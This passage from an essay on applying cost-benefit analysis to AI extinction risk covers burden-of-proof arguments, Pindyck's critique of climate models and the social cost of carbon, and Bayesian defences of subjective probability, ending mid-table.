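Narayanan and Kapoor know that people might underestimate the risk, but they deliberately leave the reasons aside, partly because they find them less persuasive. More importantly, they say, advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions on freedom, so the advocates must answer doubts about their numbers. If anyone used low estimates to justify restrictions, underestimation would deserve the same scrutiny.

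Many liberal philosophers accept a presumption of this kind. In Stanley Benn's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who interferes with someone else has to justify it. But we can't use this presumption to decide who bears the burden of proof on AI without some view of how dangerous AI is, which is part of what is in dispute. If advanced AI might kill bystanders, a company that builds it is interfering with them, and they can demand a justification for the risk. If the danger is imaginary, only the regulator is interfering, so the regulator has to justify the interference.

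A burden of proof also provides no evidence about the facts. A court that acquits someone for lack of proof has not found that person innocent. A legislature might likewise refuse to restrict AI because nobody has proved the danger, but it would learn little about the size of the danger from a list of biases that all push estimates upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes claim more than their argument supports. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. They could answer that it is easier to judge whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than to judge the risk's level, as Keynes thought was true of some probabilities, but supporters of restrictions could give the same answer.

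In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) defends the unequal burden without appealing to liberty. He is writing about claims that the far future could be astronomically valuable, but his argument is general. People can easily invent dramatic futures, such as one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, to which he would give a probability below 1 in 10^100. Most of these futures exclude one another, so they can't all have a substantial probability. He concludes that a strong claim about the future has a trivial probability by default, and that anyone who gives it a higher one must argue for it.

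The argument works well against detailed stories about AI, but less well against extinction by any route. The only alternative to that is that AI does not kill everyone, and the arithmetic doesn't make either of two possibilities tiny. Thorstad's default is also a definite view that the probability is very low, so Narayanan and Kapoor can't adopt it and still maintain that no estimate has a sound basis.

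### A risk with no baseline

Even a reliable forecast of extinction might not be the right input for an economic model, because evaluating a policy requires comparing the risk with the policy to the risk without it. For climate change, the world without a policy is fairly easy to describe, because people who pay nothing for their emissions mostly ignore them. AI has no such obvious baseline. Without human activity, there would be no AI and so no risk. A baseline in which developers make AI more capable but do nothing to keep it under control is unrealistic, because customers want products that do what they ask. Since some safety work is part of making the product, it is unclear what "the risk without safety measures" would mean.

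A modeller can avoid part of this problem by choosing a less ambitious baseline. To evaluate a particular rule, the modeller only needs to compare the world with that rule to the world without it, including whatever precautions companies would take anyway. Those precautions may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because a company profits from fixing faults that its customers notice but has less to gain from preventing a disaster that would also destroy its competitors.

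An ordinary forecast doesn't use this baseline, though, because, as Hickman points out, it already includes the chance that governments will intervene. Suppose the risk is 10% without a certain rule and 1% with it, and forecasters see a 90% chance that governments will adopt the rule. Their overall forecast is 1.9%. The rule would remove nine percentage points of risk, worth $900,000 per person. But an official looking at the overall forecast might conclude that the rule can remove at most 1.9 points, worth $190,000, and drop it as too expensive. To avoid this mistake, a modeller has to ask forecasters for one probability with the rule and another without it. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about evidence would then apply to both estimates.

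## Pindyck's critique of climate models as a precedent

Economists argued over the same kind of objection to climate models a decade before they applied cost-benefit models to AI. In 2013 Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the leading climate models "close to useless" for policy because the modelers had made up the inputs that mattered most. Critics of the AI models could use much of his argument, but the replacement he proposed is a lot like the simpler AI calculations.

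### From a ton of carbon to a price

A power company that burns coal pays for the coal but not for the harm that the carbon dioxide does to other people. The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Governments can use it to set a carbon tax or to judge a regulation. At $40 a ton, a rule that prevents a million tons of emissions has $40 million in climate benefits.

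Economists calculate this price with an integrated assessment model, which joins a simple climate model to a model of the economy. The modeller starts with a projection of economic growth and emissions over the next century or more. The climate model converts the emissions into a concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and that concentration into warming. A formula called the damage function then converts the warming into lost GDP.

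The modeller runs the model once as a baseline and again with one extra ton emitted this year. In the second run, people consume slightly less in later years. The modeller discounts these losses, so that later losses count for less, and adds them up. The total is the social cost of carbon.

*Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock 2017) describes how the US government arrived at its official social cost of carbon. In 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group of several agencies, which used three well-known models: William Nordhaus's DICE, Chris Hope's PAGE, and Richard Tol's FUND. The group's central estimate was $21 a ton in 2010 and $33 in 2013.

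### A choice of discount rate

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, complained that modellers can choose some inputs almost freely, and that these choices have huge effects on the result. His main example was the discount rate. In the standard formula it is

discount rate = δ + η × *g*.

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, about 2% a year, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If η is high, it makes less sense to sacrifice now for descendants who will be better off than we are. Finally, δ (delta) measures how much less we care about people's welfare merely because they live later.

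Nicholas Stern, who wrote an influential review of climate economics in 2007, thought it unethical to care less about later generations. He set δ close to zero and η at 1, which gives a discount rate of about 2%. Nordhaus tried to match financial market returns and set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives 5.5%. $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today at a 2% rate, but only about $5 at 5.5%.

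Most of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide lies decades ahead, so the choice of discount rate largely determines the estimated social cost of carbon. Nordhaus arrived at about $11 a ton and Stern at more than $200. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) concluded that there is hardly any need for a model, because anyone who has picked a discount rate already has a rough estimate of the social cost of carbon. Pindyck suspected that modellers who wanted a strict or lax climate policy could pick the rate that supported it.

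The discount rate doesn't explain the whole gap. Pindyck thought that Stern's assumptions about warming, damage and the cost of cutting emissions were also outside the range that most economists accept. Nor is a model flawed just because one input has a large effect. If the right carbon price depends on what we owe our great-grandchildren, that is useful to know, provided the modeller publishes results for several rates. The US working group did so, and its 2016 estimates for a ton emitted in 2020 were $12 at a discount rate of 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%.

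### Two damage functions that agree at 2°C

Pindyck was harsher about the damage function, which links temperature to GDP. He wrote that modellers had neither theory nor data for it and simply made up a formula. They can at least draw on physics to link carbon dioxide to temperature, although he thought they understated how little scientists knew about climate feedbacks.

In DICE, the modeller multiplies GDP by

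1 ÷ (1 + *aT* + *bT*²),

where *T* is the warming in degrees Celsius and *a* and *b* are numbers that the modeller chooses. With no warming, the result is 1 and GDP is unchanged. Pindyck pointed out that someone who expected damage to rise faster could replace *T*² with *T*³, and that nothing we know would rule this out.

To see how much this matters, suppose that *a* is 0.001 in both versions, and that *b* is 0.002 in the squared version and 0.001 in the cubed one. At 2°C, the sum in brackets is 1.01 either way, so both versions give a loss of about 1% of GDP. At 6°C, the squared version gives 1 + 0.006 + 0.072 = 1.078, and the cubed version gives 1 + 0.006 + 0.216 = 1.222. The losses are then:

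| Warming | GDP loss with *T*² | GDP loss with *T*³ |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| 6°C | 7.2% | 18.2% |

An economist who had seen only 1 or 2 degrees of warming could not tell the two curves apart, but at 6°C the cubic curve gives a loss two and a half times as large as the other. A curve that used a fourth power instead of the cube, and matched the same loss at 2°C, would give a loss of about 40% at 6°C.

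The agreement at low temperatures is not well founded either. Most modellers choose numbers that give a loss of 1% or 2% of GDP at 2°C and up to 4% at 3 or 4°C. Nordhaus supported his choice by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, which had put the loss at 4°C between 1% and 5%. But the panel had taken that range from a survey of integrated assessment models, which is why Pindyck called the reasoning "a bit circular".

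Economists have good data on how weather affects harvests and deaths. But these data cover small changes over short periods, so they can't show what 5°C of warming would do over several decades. They also give reason to doubt the form of the damage function. Pindyck cites evidence from 136 countries that heat slows economic growth instead of lowering GDP once. If a country's growth falls from 2% to 1.9% a year, after 100 years it is about 9% poorer than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening.

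Pindyck thought the worst consequence was that economists could learn nothing about catastrophe from the models. At ordinary discount rates, a loss of a few percent of GDP many decades from now has little present value, so the case for deep cuts in emissions depends mainly on a small chance of an enormous loss. To estimate that loss, a modeller has to put 5 or 7 degrees of warming into a formula fitted to guesses about 2 to 4 degrees, an exercise that Pindyck called meaningless.

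### Why he thought simulation adds nothing

Modellers who don't know the value of *b* can give it a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The US working group did this for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. It drew 10,000 values for each of five economic scenarios and ran all three models on them, for a total of 150,000 runs per discount rate.

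In a 2015 paper, Pindyck asked what we can learn by assigning arbitrary distributions to the numbers in an arbitrary formula, and answered "Nothing." Suppose a modeller uses the squared damage function and draws *b* at random between 0.001 and 0.003. The loss at 6°C will then fall between 4% and 10%, with an average of about 7%. No draw can produce the 18% loss of the cubed version, because the modeller left that version out. More draws give a more precise estimate of the average loss under the modeller's assumptions, but they don't make that average more accurate.

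The choice of distribution matters too. Pindyck had earlier compared three plausible distributions for future warming. All three had the same average and variance, but they implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid the warming.

"Nothing" is an exaggeration because, as Kay accepts, a simulation can show which assumptions matter most. But a modeller who includes both damage functions must still decide how much weight to give each, and the simulation provides no evidence about that. Jones's simulations with his AI model have the same problem.

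### The case for keeping the models

Metcalf and Stock replied to Pindyck in a journal symposium to which he also contributed. They argued, mostly on practical grounds, that agencies have to weigh costs against benefits before the science is settled. An agency that leaves climate damage out of the calculation in effect values it at zero, which they thought was the one value everyone could rule out.

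They could cite a court ruling in support. In 2006 the agency that sets US fuel-economy standards declined to put a dollar value on cutting carbon emissions because published estimates varied so widely. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, holding that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of a worldwide estimate of $14 and a low estimate of zero.

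The argument that an agency needs some number above zero settles little. The $7 figure met that demand, but hardly anyone would call it well founded. Nor does it follow that the number should come from an integrated assessment model.

Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, defended the models. He argued that much of the uncertainty reflects gaps in scientific knowledge, and that any other way of building or using the models would face the same gaps. Pindyck could accept this. He complained that the modellers had oversold their results, not that they were incompetent, and he said they could not have derived the shape of the damage function from any economic theory.

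Metcalf and Stock were more hopeful about the gaps. They described new research that builds damage estimates from detailed data, such as a study combining property values, elevation maps and hurricane tracks on the US East Coast. This work should improve the damage function for modest warming. They thought that was important in its own right because modest warming will hurt vulnerable communities in the coming decades. But they conceded that a climate catastrophe would cause damage largely in other ways, so the new research does little to answer Pindyck's main criticism.

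Pindyck accepted that a flawed model might be better than none if modellers were honest about the flaws, but he wrote that a complicated model gives a personal opinion "a veneer of scientific legitimacy". He recalled the "Limits to Growth" models of the 1970s, which forecast economic collapse as the world ran out of oil and metals. They left out the way rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce resource and look for substitutes. He thought people trusted them partly because they ran on a computer. He did not equate climate models with these, and he thought early climate models had been valuable teaching tools, but he objected to using climate models to make forecasts or set a carbon price.

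### Pindyck's simpler calculation

Pindyck wanted to replace the models with expert opinion and some short arithmetic. Experts would first state the probability that climate change will cut GDP by various large amounts. In his example, fifty years from now there is a 20% chance of a 10% loss, a 10% chance of a 30% loss and a 5% chance of a 50% loss. The expected loss is

(0.2 × 10%) + (0.1 × 30%) + (0.05 × 50%) = 7.5% of GDP.

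Next, the experts would say how far emissions must fall to prevent these outcomes. The social cost of carbon is then the present value of the losses avoided, divided by the number of tons by which emissions would have to fall. The calculation needs no damage function because it doesn't depend on whether the loss comes from extreme warming or from moderate warming that does unexpected harm.

One of Pindyck's later examples, using a discount rate of 4%, gives a benefit of $89 trillion for an emissions cut of 1.1 trillion tons, or $81 a ton. The value per ton rises to $121 at 2.5% and falls to $65 at 6%, a much smaller change than in the usual models, because he discounts future emission cuts as well as future benefits, and the two effects partly cancel.

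Pindyck knew that these probabilities would be subjective. He asked only that they be "plausible", meaning acceptable to a range of economists and climate scientists. He compared the problem to judging the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts had no data or models that could give a reliable probability, so they worked with events that could reasonably be expected to happen. Pindyck thought their estimates were still useful for judging the value of an arms control agreement. He offered no evidence that the estimates were accurate, and such evidence would be hard to find because the war never happened.

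Pindyck also did not think ignorance was a reason to delay cutting emissions, which he described as insurance against an unlikely catastrophe. He favoured a carbon tax that would start near the official figure and go up or down as economists learned more.

Metcalf and Stock had several objections to relying on experts. Pindyck had written that experts could base their opinions on integrated assessment models, but Metcalf and Stock took him to be proposing a panel whose members could not use them. They objected that this would exclude many of the best-informed people and look arbitrary to a court. A stronger objection was that the choice of members would be political, because the US government usually balances its expert panels by viewpoint, and that outsiders could not check a panel's judgement by rerunning it, as they can with a model. Howard and Sylvan (2016) suggested a compromise in which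 economists keep the models but use surveys of experts to set the uncertain numbers in them.

### What the experts answered

Pindyck tried his method in 2016 and reported the results in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018). He searched for highly cited publications on climate change and emailed 6,833 of their authors. About 1,000 replied, but only around 9% of those he emailed gave usable answers.

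Pindyck asked how fast emissions would grow without new policies, and how likely climate change was to reduce world GDP in fifty years by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. He also asked how much slower emissions would have to grow to prevent a loss of 20% or more. He then calculated a social cost of carbon from each person's answers. The average was $291 a ton, when the official US figure was about $40. The average was $174 among economists and $316 among climate scientists.

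The high prices came from respondents' fear of catastrophe. When Pindyck fitted a single distribution to everyone's answers, the chance of losing at least a fifth of world GDP was about 26%. Respondents who felt reasonably confident about their probabilities gave lower ones for extreme losses, and their answers implied a price between $108 and $138 a ton. When Pindyck also removed more of the extreme answers, the range fell to between $67 and $86.

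Pindyck gave several reasons to distrust the averages. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and some may have exaggerated on purpose. Honest mistakes could also push the average up, because someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 2% can easily overstate it by ten percentage points but cannot understate it by more than two.

The spread of answers is a bigger problem for Pindyck's proposal. In 2015 he had expected experts to agree on the chance of catastrophe, or at least on a range, more easily than on the details of a model. But when he applied the same 3% discount rate to everyone's answers, about a third of the individual estimates were below $100 a ton, while a few were above $1,000. Using one rate removed most of the dispute about discounting but left an equally stubborn one about the risk, mainly about the probabilities. He declined to recommend a single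 figure and left readers to choose between roughly $80 and $200, depending on whose expertise they trusted.

### The official figure since 2017

The official figure's later history supports Pindyck's claim that a modeller can get almost any result. In 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), EPA then used similar models but counted only damage within the United States and applied discount rates of 3% and 7%. Its estimates in a 2019 rule ranged from $1 to $8 a ton.

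President Biden reinstated the group and its earlier estimates in 2021. In 2023, EPA published new estimates for a ton emitted in 2030, ranging from $140 at a 2.5% discount rate to $380 at 1.5%. These drew on newer science and are not strictly comparable with the 2019 figures. Still, EPA's estimates rose from single digits to hundreds of dollars in four years, and much of the change came from decisions about whose losses to count and how to discount them.

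In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group again. In May Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* to consider greenhouse gases only where the law plainly requires it. He wrote that even agencies required by a court ruling to count emissions should not put a dollar value on them, because the uncertainties are "too great". The figure he revoked was $190 a ton, according to Chemnick (2025), *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*.

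Some of Clark's reasons match Pindyck's, including the dispute over discount rates and the weak link between warming and economic damage. But Clark also questioned whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which Pindyck never doubted. The two men drew opposite conclusions. Pindyck thought the official figure was too low, although industry groups had often cited him against it, according to *How Much Higher?*, a page from the advocacy project Cost of Carbon. In an article for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, he urged politicians to accept that the social cost of carbon is above zero and to tax emissions accordingly.

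In 2026 EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and in September it repealed the limits on carbon emissions from power plants. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) report in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* that EPA has also proposed to declare that it has no authority to regulate those emissions. They work for an environmental group that is suing over the repeal. If EPA's proposal survives in court, the price of carbon will no longer matter for rules on those emissions.

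Clark's memo shows that when officials accept that a risk is too uncertain to price, their analysis can leave out the danger while still counting the costs of regulation in dollars. The same would happen if an agency declined to estimate the probability of AI-caused extinction but kept using cost-benefit analysis for everything else.

### Attacked or recommended?

Pindyck's papers support critics of AI models less than those critics might expect. He thought subjective probabilities of catastrophe were the best available basis for climate policy, and his own method requires them. Jones's basic calculation, which multiplies a 1% risk by $10 million, has much the same form. Both inputs are visible, and a reader who prefers 0.1% can redo the calculation in a few seconds. Jones also says his results are not predictions, so his use of them is close to the teaching use that Pindyck accepted even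 for DICE.

More ambitious AI models are closer to the climate models Pindyck criticized. To find the highest acceptable risk, a threshold model needs a formula for how much better off people would be if AI made them far richer. Economists can check such a formula only against incomes that people have had. If they apply it to a society a hundred times richer, they are extrapolating far beyond their data, as a climate modeller does when putting 6°C into a curve fitted at 2°C.

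The discount rate, the most influential input in climate models, matters fairly little for AI if the danger is near and the model counts only people now alive. Lowering the rate from 5% to 1% makes a loss a century away count almost fifty times as much, but a loss ten years away only about one and a half times as much. The most influential input is then the extinction probability, and estimates of it differ by much more than the factor of about twenty between Stern's carbon price and Nordhaus's.

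The argument that the right number is "certainly not zero" is also weaker for AI. Pindyck and his critics all agreed that carbon emissions do harm, and even Nordhaus's $11 a ton would justify a modest tax. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk from misaligned AI may be zero. Showing that it is positive would not achieve much either, since by Jones's method a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would justify spending only one cent per person.

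Pindyck's method would be harder to apply to AI than to the climate. It requires probabilities that a range of experts would accept, and the published guesses for AI differ too much for that. Warming also builds up over decades, so his carbon tax could start low and change as economists learned more, but an AI catastrophe might happen too quickly for anyone to correct the first guess.

The method also requires an estimate of what it would take to remove the danger. Most of Pindyck's respondents thought that emissions would have to fall by 1% to 3% a year to prevent a loss of a fifth of world GDP. AI safety has no unit equivalent to a ton of carbon dioxide, and nobody can say how much research or regulation would bring an extinction probability of 1% close to zero. If experts agreed on the 1%, economists could calculate what removing the risk would be worth, but not how much each dollar spent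 on safety would reduce it.

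## The Bayesian reply: a probability is a degree of belief

Pindyck turned to subjective probabilities because climate science couldn't supply anything better. Bayesians don't regard them as second best, because they think every probability is a degree of belief, and a unique event can have one as easily as a coin toss can. Bruno de Finetti's *On the Probability Concept* (1933) begins by observing that everyone already makes conjectures and uses the probability of those conjectures to control their actions.

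But if a probability is only a state of mind, it is unclear why it should obey any rules or why a government should care about it.

### A bet that loses either way

De Finetti and Frank Ramsey used bets to answer the question about rules. They measured the strength of a belief by the price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet on it. Suppose a woman would buy or sell a ticket for 60 cents if it paid $1 in the event of rain tomorrow. Her credence in rain is then 60%.

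Suppose she also has a credence of 50% that tomorrow will be dry. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so she loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If her credences were 50% and 40%, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 90 cents, and she would have to pay out $1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two credences add up to 100%.

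Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, two mathematicians independently proved the converse in 1955: someone whose prices follow the rules can't face a certain loss from any finite set of bets at those prices.

Ramsey and de Finetti saw a deeper fault in her credences than the lost 10 cents. Her prices show a kind of inconsistency, because the two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar and she has priced them at $1.10. The loss itself can't be the fault, since she can refuse to bet, and a generous bookmaker who took the other side of each bet would give her a certain profit at the same prices.

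This constraint is real but weak. Someone who assigns 1% to extinction and 99% to survival satisfies it, and so does someone who assigns 95% to extinction and 5% to survival.

Bets on extinction have another problem. Even a person certain that AI will kill everyone would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if it does, because nobody will be left to cash it. Bayesians therefore need a theory that covers more than betting to connect credences about extinction with choices.

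### What Savage proved

The American statistician Leonard Savage published such a theory in 1954. In the second edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) introduces it with the example of an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and the sixth might be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg has two possible states, good or rotten, and each act has a consequence in each state.

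Savage set out seven postulates about a person's preferences among acts. The first requires the person to be able to rank any two acts, and to rank A above C if they rank A above B and B above C. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires the person to choose between two acts without regard to any state of the world in which both have the same consequence. For example, someone choosing between two insurance policies that pay the same after a fire should consider only what they pay in other cases.

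Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven postulates chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with a single probability for each event and a utility for each consequence. The person doesn't have to calculate anything or think about probabilities. An observer could work out the probabilities from enough of the person's choices.

Suppose that a six-egg omelette is worth 6 points to the cook, a five-egg one 5 points and no omelette nothing, and that washing a saucer costs half a point. If *r* is the chance that the egg is rotten, the expected utilities are:

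- into the bowl: 6 × (1 − *r*)
- into the saucer: 5.5 × (1 − *r*) + 4.5 × *r* = 5.5 − *r*
- throw it away: 5

The saucer is best if *r* is between 10% and 50%. A cook who uses the saucer may never have thought of a number, but with these values the choice makes sense only if *r* is in that range.

Like the betting argument, the theorem is about consistency. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that accuracy plays no part in it. A gambler who feels lucky at roulette can satisfy every postulate while holding credences that differ from the wheel's real frequencies. Savage himself described his theory of probability as "a code of consistency for the person applying it", and he used it to check his own decisions. When the French economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to a puzzle were inconsistent, Savage changed them.

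Binmore doubts that consistency should always come first. Physicists know that relativity and quantum theory conflict, but they keep both because each makes accurate predictions. Inconsistent credences can also be useful. In a desert, a woman who gives rain a 6% chance and dry weather a 95% chance is inconsistent, because the two add up to 101%, but she will plan her days better than a neighbour who consistently gives rain 80% and dry weather 20%.

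### Doubt about the probability itself

A modeller who writes down 5% is usually unsure of the 5%, and critics take this as a reason not to use the figure. Bayesians would include the doubt in the calculation. Suppose a modeller has two theories of advanced AI. On the alarming theory, to which she gives a credence of 10%, the extinction risk is 20%. On the reassuring theory, which gets the other 90%, the risk is 0.01%. Her overall probability is

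(0.1 × 20%) + (0.9 × 0.01%) = 2.009%.

Nearly all of this comes from the alarming theory. If the reassuring theory put the risk at zero, the total would still be 2%. A critic who thinks the worry probably rests on a mistake therefore has to say how probable the mistake is.

For a decision that someone faces only once, the average is all that matters. With a value of a statistical life of $10 million, the expected loss is $200,900 per person, whether the modeller multiplies $10 million by 2.009% or calculates the loss under each theory and averages the two. Savage considered adding second-order probabilities to express how sure people were of their first-order ones. He rejected the idea partly because averaging the first-order probabilities would give a "composite" probability that would guide the choice anyway.

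The spread matters as soon as there is something to learn. Savage imagined a person who is convinced that a penny either always lands heads or always lands tails, but doesn't know which, so he gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss. For a bet on that toss, he is in the same position as someone with a fair coin. After it, he knows how every later toss will land, while the person with the fair coin has learned nothing about later tosses.

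Now give the modeller an experiment. It has an 80% chance of a worrying result if the alarming theory is true, and a 20% chance if the reassuring one is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences, gives her credence in the alarming theory after a worrying result:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%.

Her probability of extinction rises to about 6%, whereas a comforting result would have lowered it to about 0.55%. Suppose a safety programme costs $50,000 per person and would halve the risk, so that it breaks even at a risk of 1%. At her initial 2%, she should fund it. But if she can run the experiment first, she can save the money when the result is comforting, and that option is worth about $16,600 per person. This assumes that waiting does no harm, which may be false if the danger is close.

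The spread also matters when people face a risk repeatedly. If the risk is certainly 2% a year, the chance of extinction within 50 years is about 64%. If there is a 10% chance that the risk is 20% a year and a 90% chance that it is 0.01% a year, the average is still about 2%, but the chance of extinction within 50 years is only about 10%. This is because extinction probably comes within a few years if the risk is high, and is unlikely over the whole period if the risk is low. A modeller who puts an average annual risk into a long-run model can therefore greatly overestimate the chance of extinction.

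### What a refusal implies

Bayesians also argue that a government that declines to estimate the extinction probability still has to decide what to do about AI. The $20,000 safety programme from earlier, which would halve the risk, breaks even if the risk is 0.4%, so in deciding whether to fund it, a government acts as if the risk were either above or below that figure. Waiting for better evidence is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the risk during the wait is small enough.

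The argument shows less about the government's beliefs than it seems to. Officials might reject the programme because they doubt it works. If they think it would remove only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even probability rises from 0.4% to 4%. They might also think the state has no authority to act, whatever the risk. As Sunstein's Labradors illustrate, a probability inferred from a choice can have no basis.

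The argument holds only if the programme would halve the risk and its cost is the only objection to it. An official who accepts both conditions can reasonably reject the programme only if they think the risk is below 0.4%. They can't avoid that judgement by calling the probability unknowable.

### Why say the number aloud?

Someone could accept all this and still keep their probability private. In a 2024 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander argued for stating it. He also coined "safe uncertainty fallacy" for treating a risk as harmless because nobody knows its size.

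He first argues that words can hide large differences in likelihood. People are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but nobody thinks the two are equally unlikely. We could invent more phrases to mark the difference, or we could use percentages, which amount to a hundred phrases that everyone already knows how to rank. He doesn't think this creates false precision, because studies have found that superforecasters' estimates become less accurate when rounded, for example from 23% to 20%.

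He also doesn't think a probability has to show how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you know is biased if you have no idea which way. In the same way, a philosopher of religion and a teenager can both say "I'm not sure" about God, and anyone who wants to know how much thought lies behind the answer can ask. He is right about single choices, but a forecaster who publishes only the average leaves out the spread, which a reader also needs when deciding whether to pay for more research.

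Alexander next argues from the success of forecasters. Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. An oil trader who relied on such figures would do better over time than one who used random numbers. Since the 17% does everything a probability should do, Alexander sees no reason to deny that it is the chance of impeachment. If critics insist, he will call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. He then gives his own shmrobability of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. But the trader trusts the 17% because Samotsvety has been right about similar questions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. So although Alexander has shown that a credence about a unique event can be good, he has not shown that his 20% is.

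Molly Hickman, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that when forecasters state a probability as a number, other people can see it change. In December 2021, Metaculus asked its forecasters whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Within days they put the chance at 34%. By late January it was 45%, and on 11 February it jumped to 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Hickman thinks a reader would have struggled to combine the conflicting news reports without the forecasts.

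She uses this against Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that a forecasting tournament on extinction might give different numbers if someone repeated it. She counts such changes in the forecasts' favour, because forecasts *should* change when the evidence does. That is fair if new evidence causes the change. But if the numbers move because the organizers invited different people or reworded the question, we learn little about the risk. The Ukraine question also had an answer within three months, so everyone could see that the forecasters had been moving in the right direction, whereas a forecast about 2100 could move in the wrong direction for decades without anyone knowing.

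### Savage's small worlds

Savage himself gave his critics an argument. Taken to its extreme, his theory would require a person to plan their whole life in one decision, after considering every possible state of the world. He called that "utterly ridiculous" and said people can't even plan a picnic or play chess this way. In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay and King quote his remark about the picnic, as Savage's son Sam notes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

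Savage's remedy was to work with "small worlds", simplified versions of a problem in which a person can list the relevant states and acts. Binmore concludes that economists should stop claiming that the theory is the only rational way to make every decision, because in a large world some events will surprise everybody. He compares insisting on it everywhere to using flat geometry on a globe. Flat geometry works in a garden, but the angles of a continent-sized triangle add up to more than 180 degrees.

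Binmore also writes that Savage thought it ridiculous to apply the theory outside a small world, a stricter limit than Savage's text requires. *Are Rational Actor Models Rational Outside Small Worlds* reads him the same way, taking "utterly ridiculous" as a verdict on large problems in general, but Savage was ridiculing the idea of making a single plan for a whole life. He thought people make small worlds out of large ones all the time by ignoring most of what could happen. A man choosing between a sedan and a convertible treats each car as a definite prize, although the convertible's value depends on whether he ever gets the long, sunny holiday he hopes for. A cost-benefit model of AI simplifies in the same way when it gives "a future with AI" a single value.

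It is harder to say whether that simplification is good. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience, but nobody has experience of choosing one for a technology that might cause human extinction.

He did find one condition, which AI fails. People's choices in a small world reveal their true probabilities only if the event in question doesn't change how much the prizes are worth. Lottery numbers pass, because a car is worth the same to the winner whichever number comes up. But suppose an investor gives a 50% chance to a future in which AI makes everyone rich, and an extra dollar would be worth only a quarter as much to her in that future. The price she would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens is

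(0.5 × 0.25) ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 20 cents.

An observer would conclude that she believes 20% when she believes 50%. Extinction is the limiting case, since the dollar is then worth nothing and the implied probability is zero. This is a good reason not to infer the risk from bets or market prices, but it is not an objection to stating a credence directly.

The small-worlds rejoinder therefore defeats the strongest Bayesian claim, that every rational person must decide about AI by maximizing expected utility. But it doesn't show that doing so is a mistake. Binmore himself thinks Bayesian decision theory is arguably at least as good a modelling tool as any now available.

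### Priors that no evidence constrains

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a degree of belief but not how to choose the first one. Alexander suggests that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. He expects people to object, and takes the objection as proof that they know a good deal, such as that the world has lasted a very long time and that most technologies don't destroy it. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* called the 50% claim insane.

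Treating possibilities as equally likely when you know nothing about them does fail as a general rule. Suppose you have no idea whether AI, a virus or an asteroid will be the first to wipe out humanity. You can't give each a 50% chance, because only one can come first, and a bookmaker could sell you a $1 ticket on each for 50 cents, knowing that at most one would pay out. Savage had a similar example, in which an urn holds two balls, each either black or white. If we treat "both white", "both black" and "one of each" as equally likely, the chance of one of each is a third. If we instead treat each ball as equally likely to be black or white, independently of the other, the chance is a half. Savage declined to choose between these answers. He took the conflict as a sign that we can't neatly divide what bears on a question into things we know and things we know nothing about. This is close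 to Alexander's more important point that nobody starts out knowing nothing.

On Binmore's reading, Savage thought people should build a prior by imagining the evidence they might see, asking what they would believe after each piece, and adjusting their answers until they are consistent. Hickman's sceptic, whose one-in-a-million estimate clashed with how she would react to a cyberattack, had skipped this exercise. The exercise removes contradictions, but two careful people can finish it with very different priors.

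Bayesians reply that evidence will bring people's credences closer together. The table shows how four people's credence in the alarming theory changes as independent experiments like the one above produce worrying results.

| Starting credence | After one worrying result | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99.9% |
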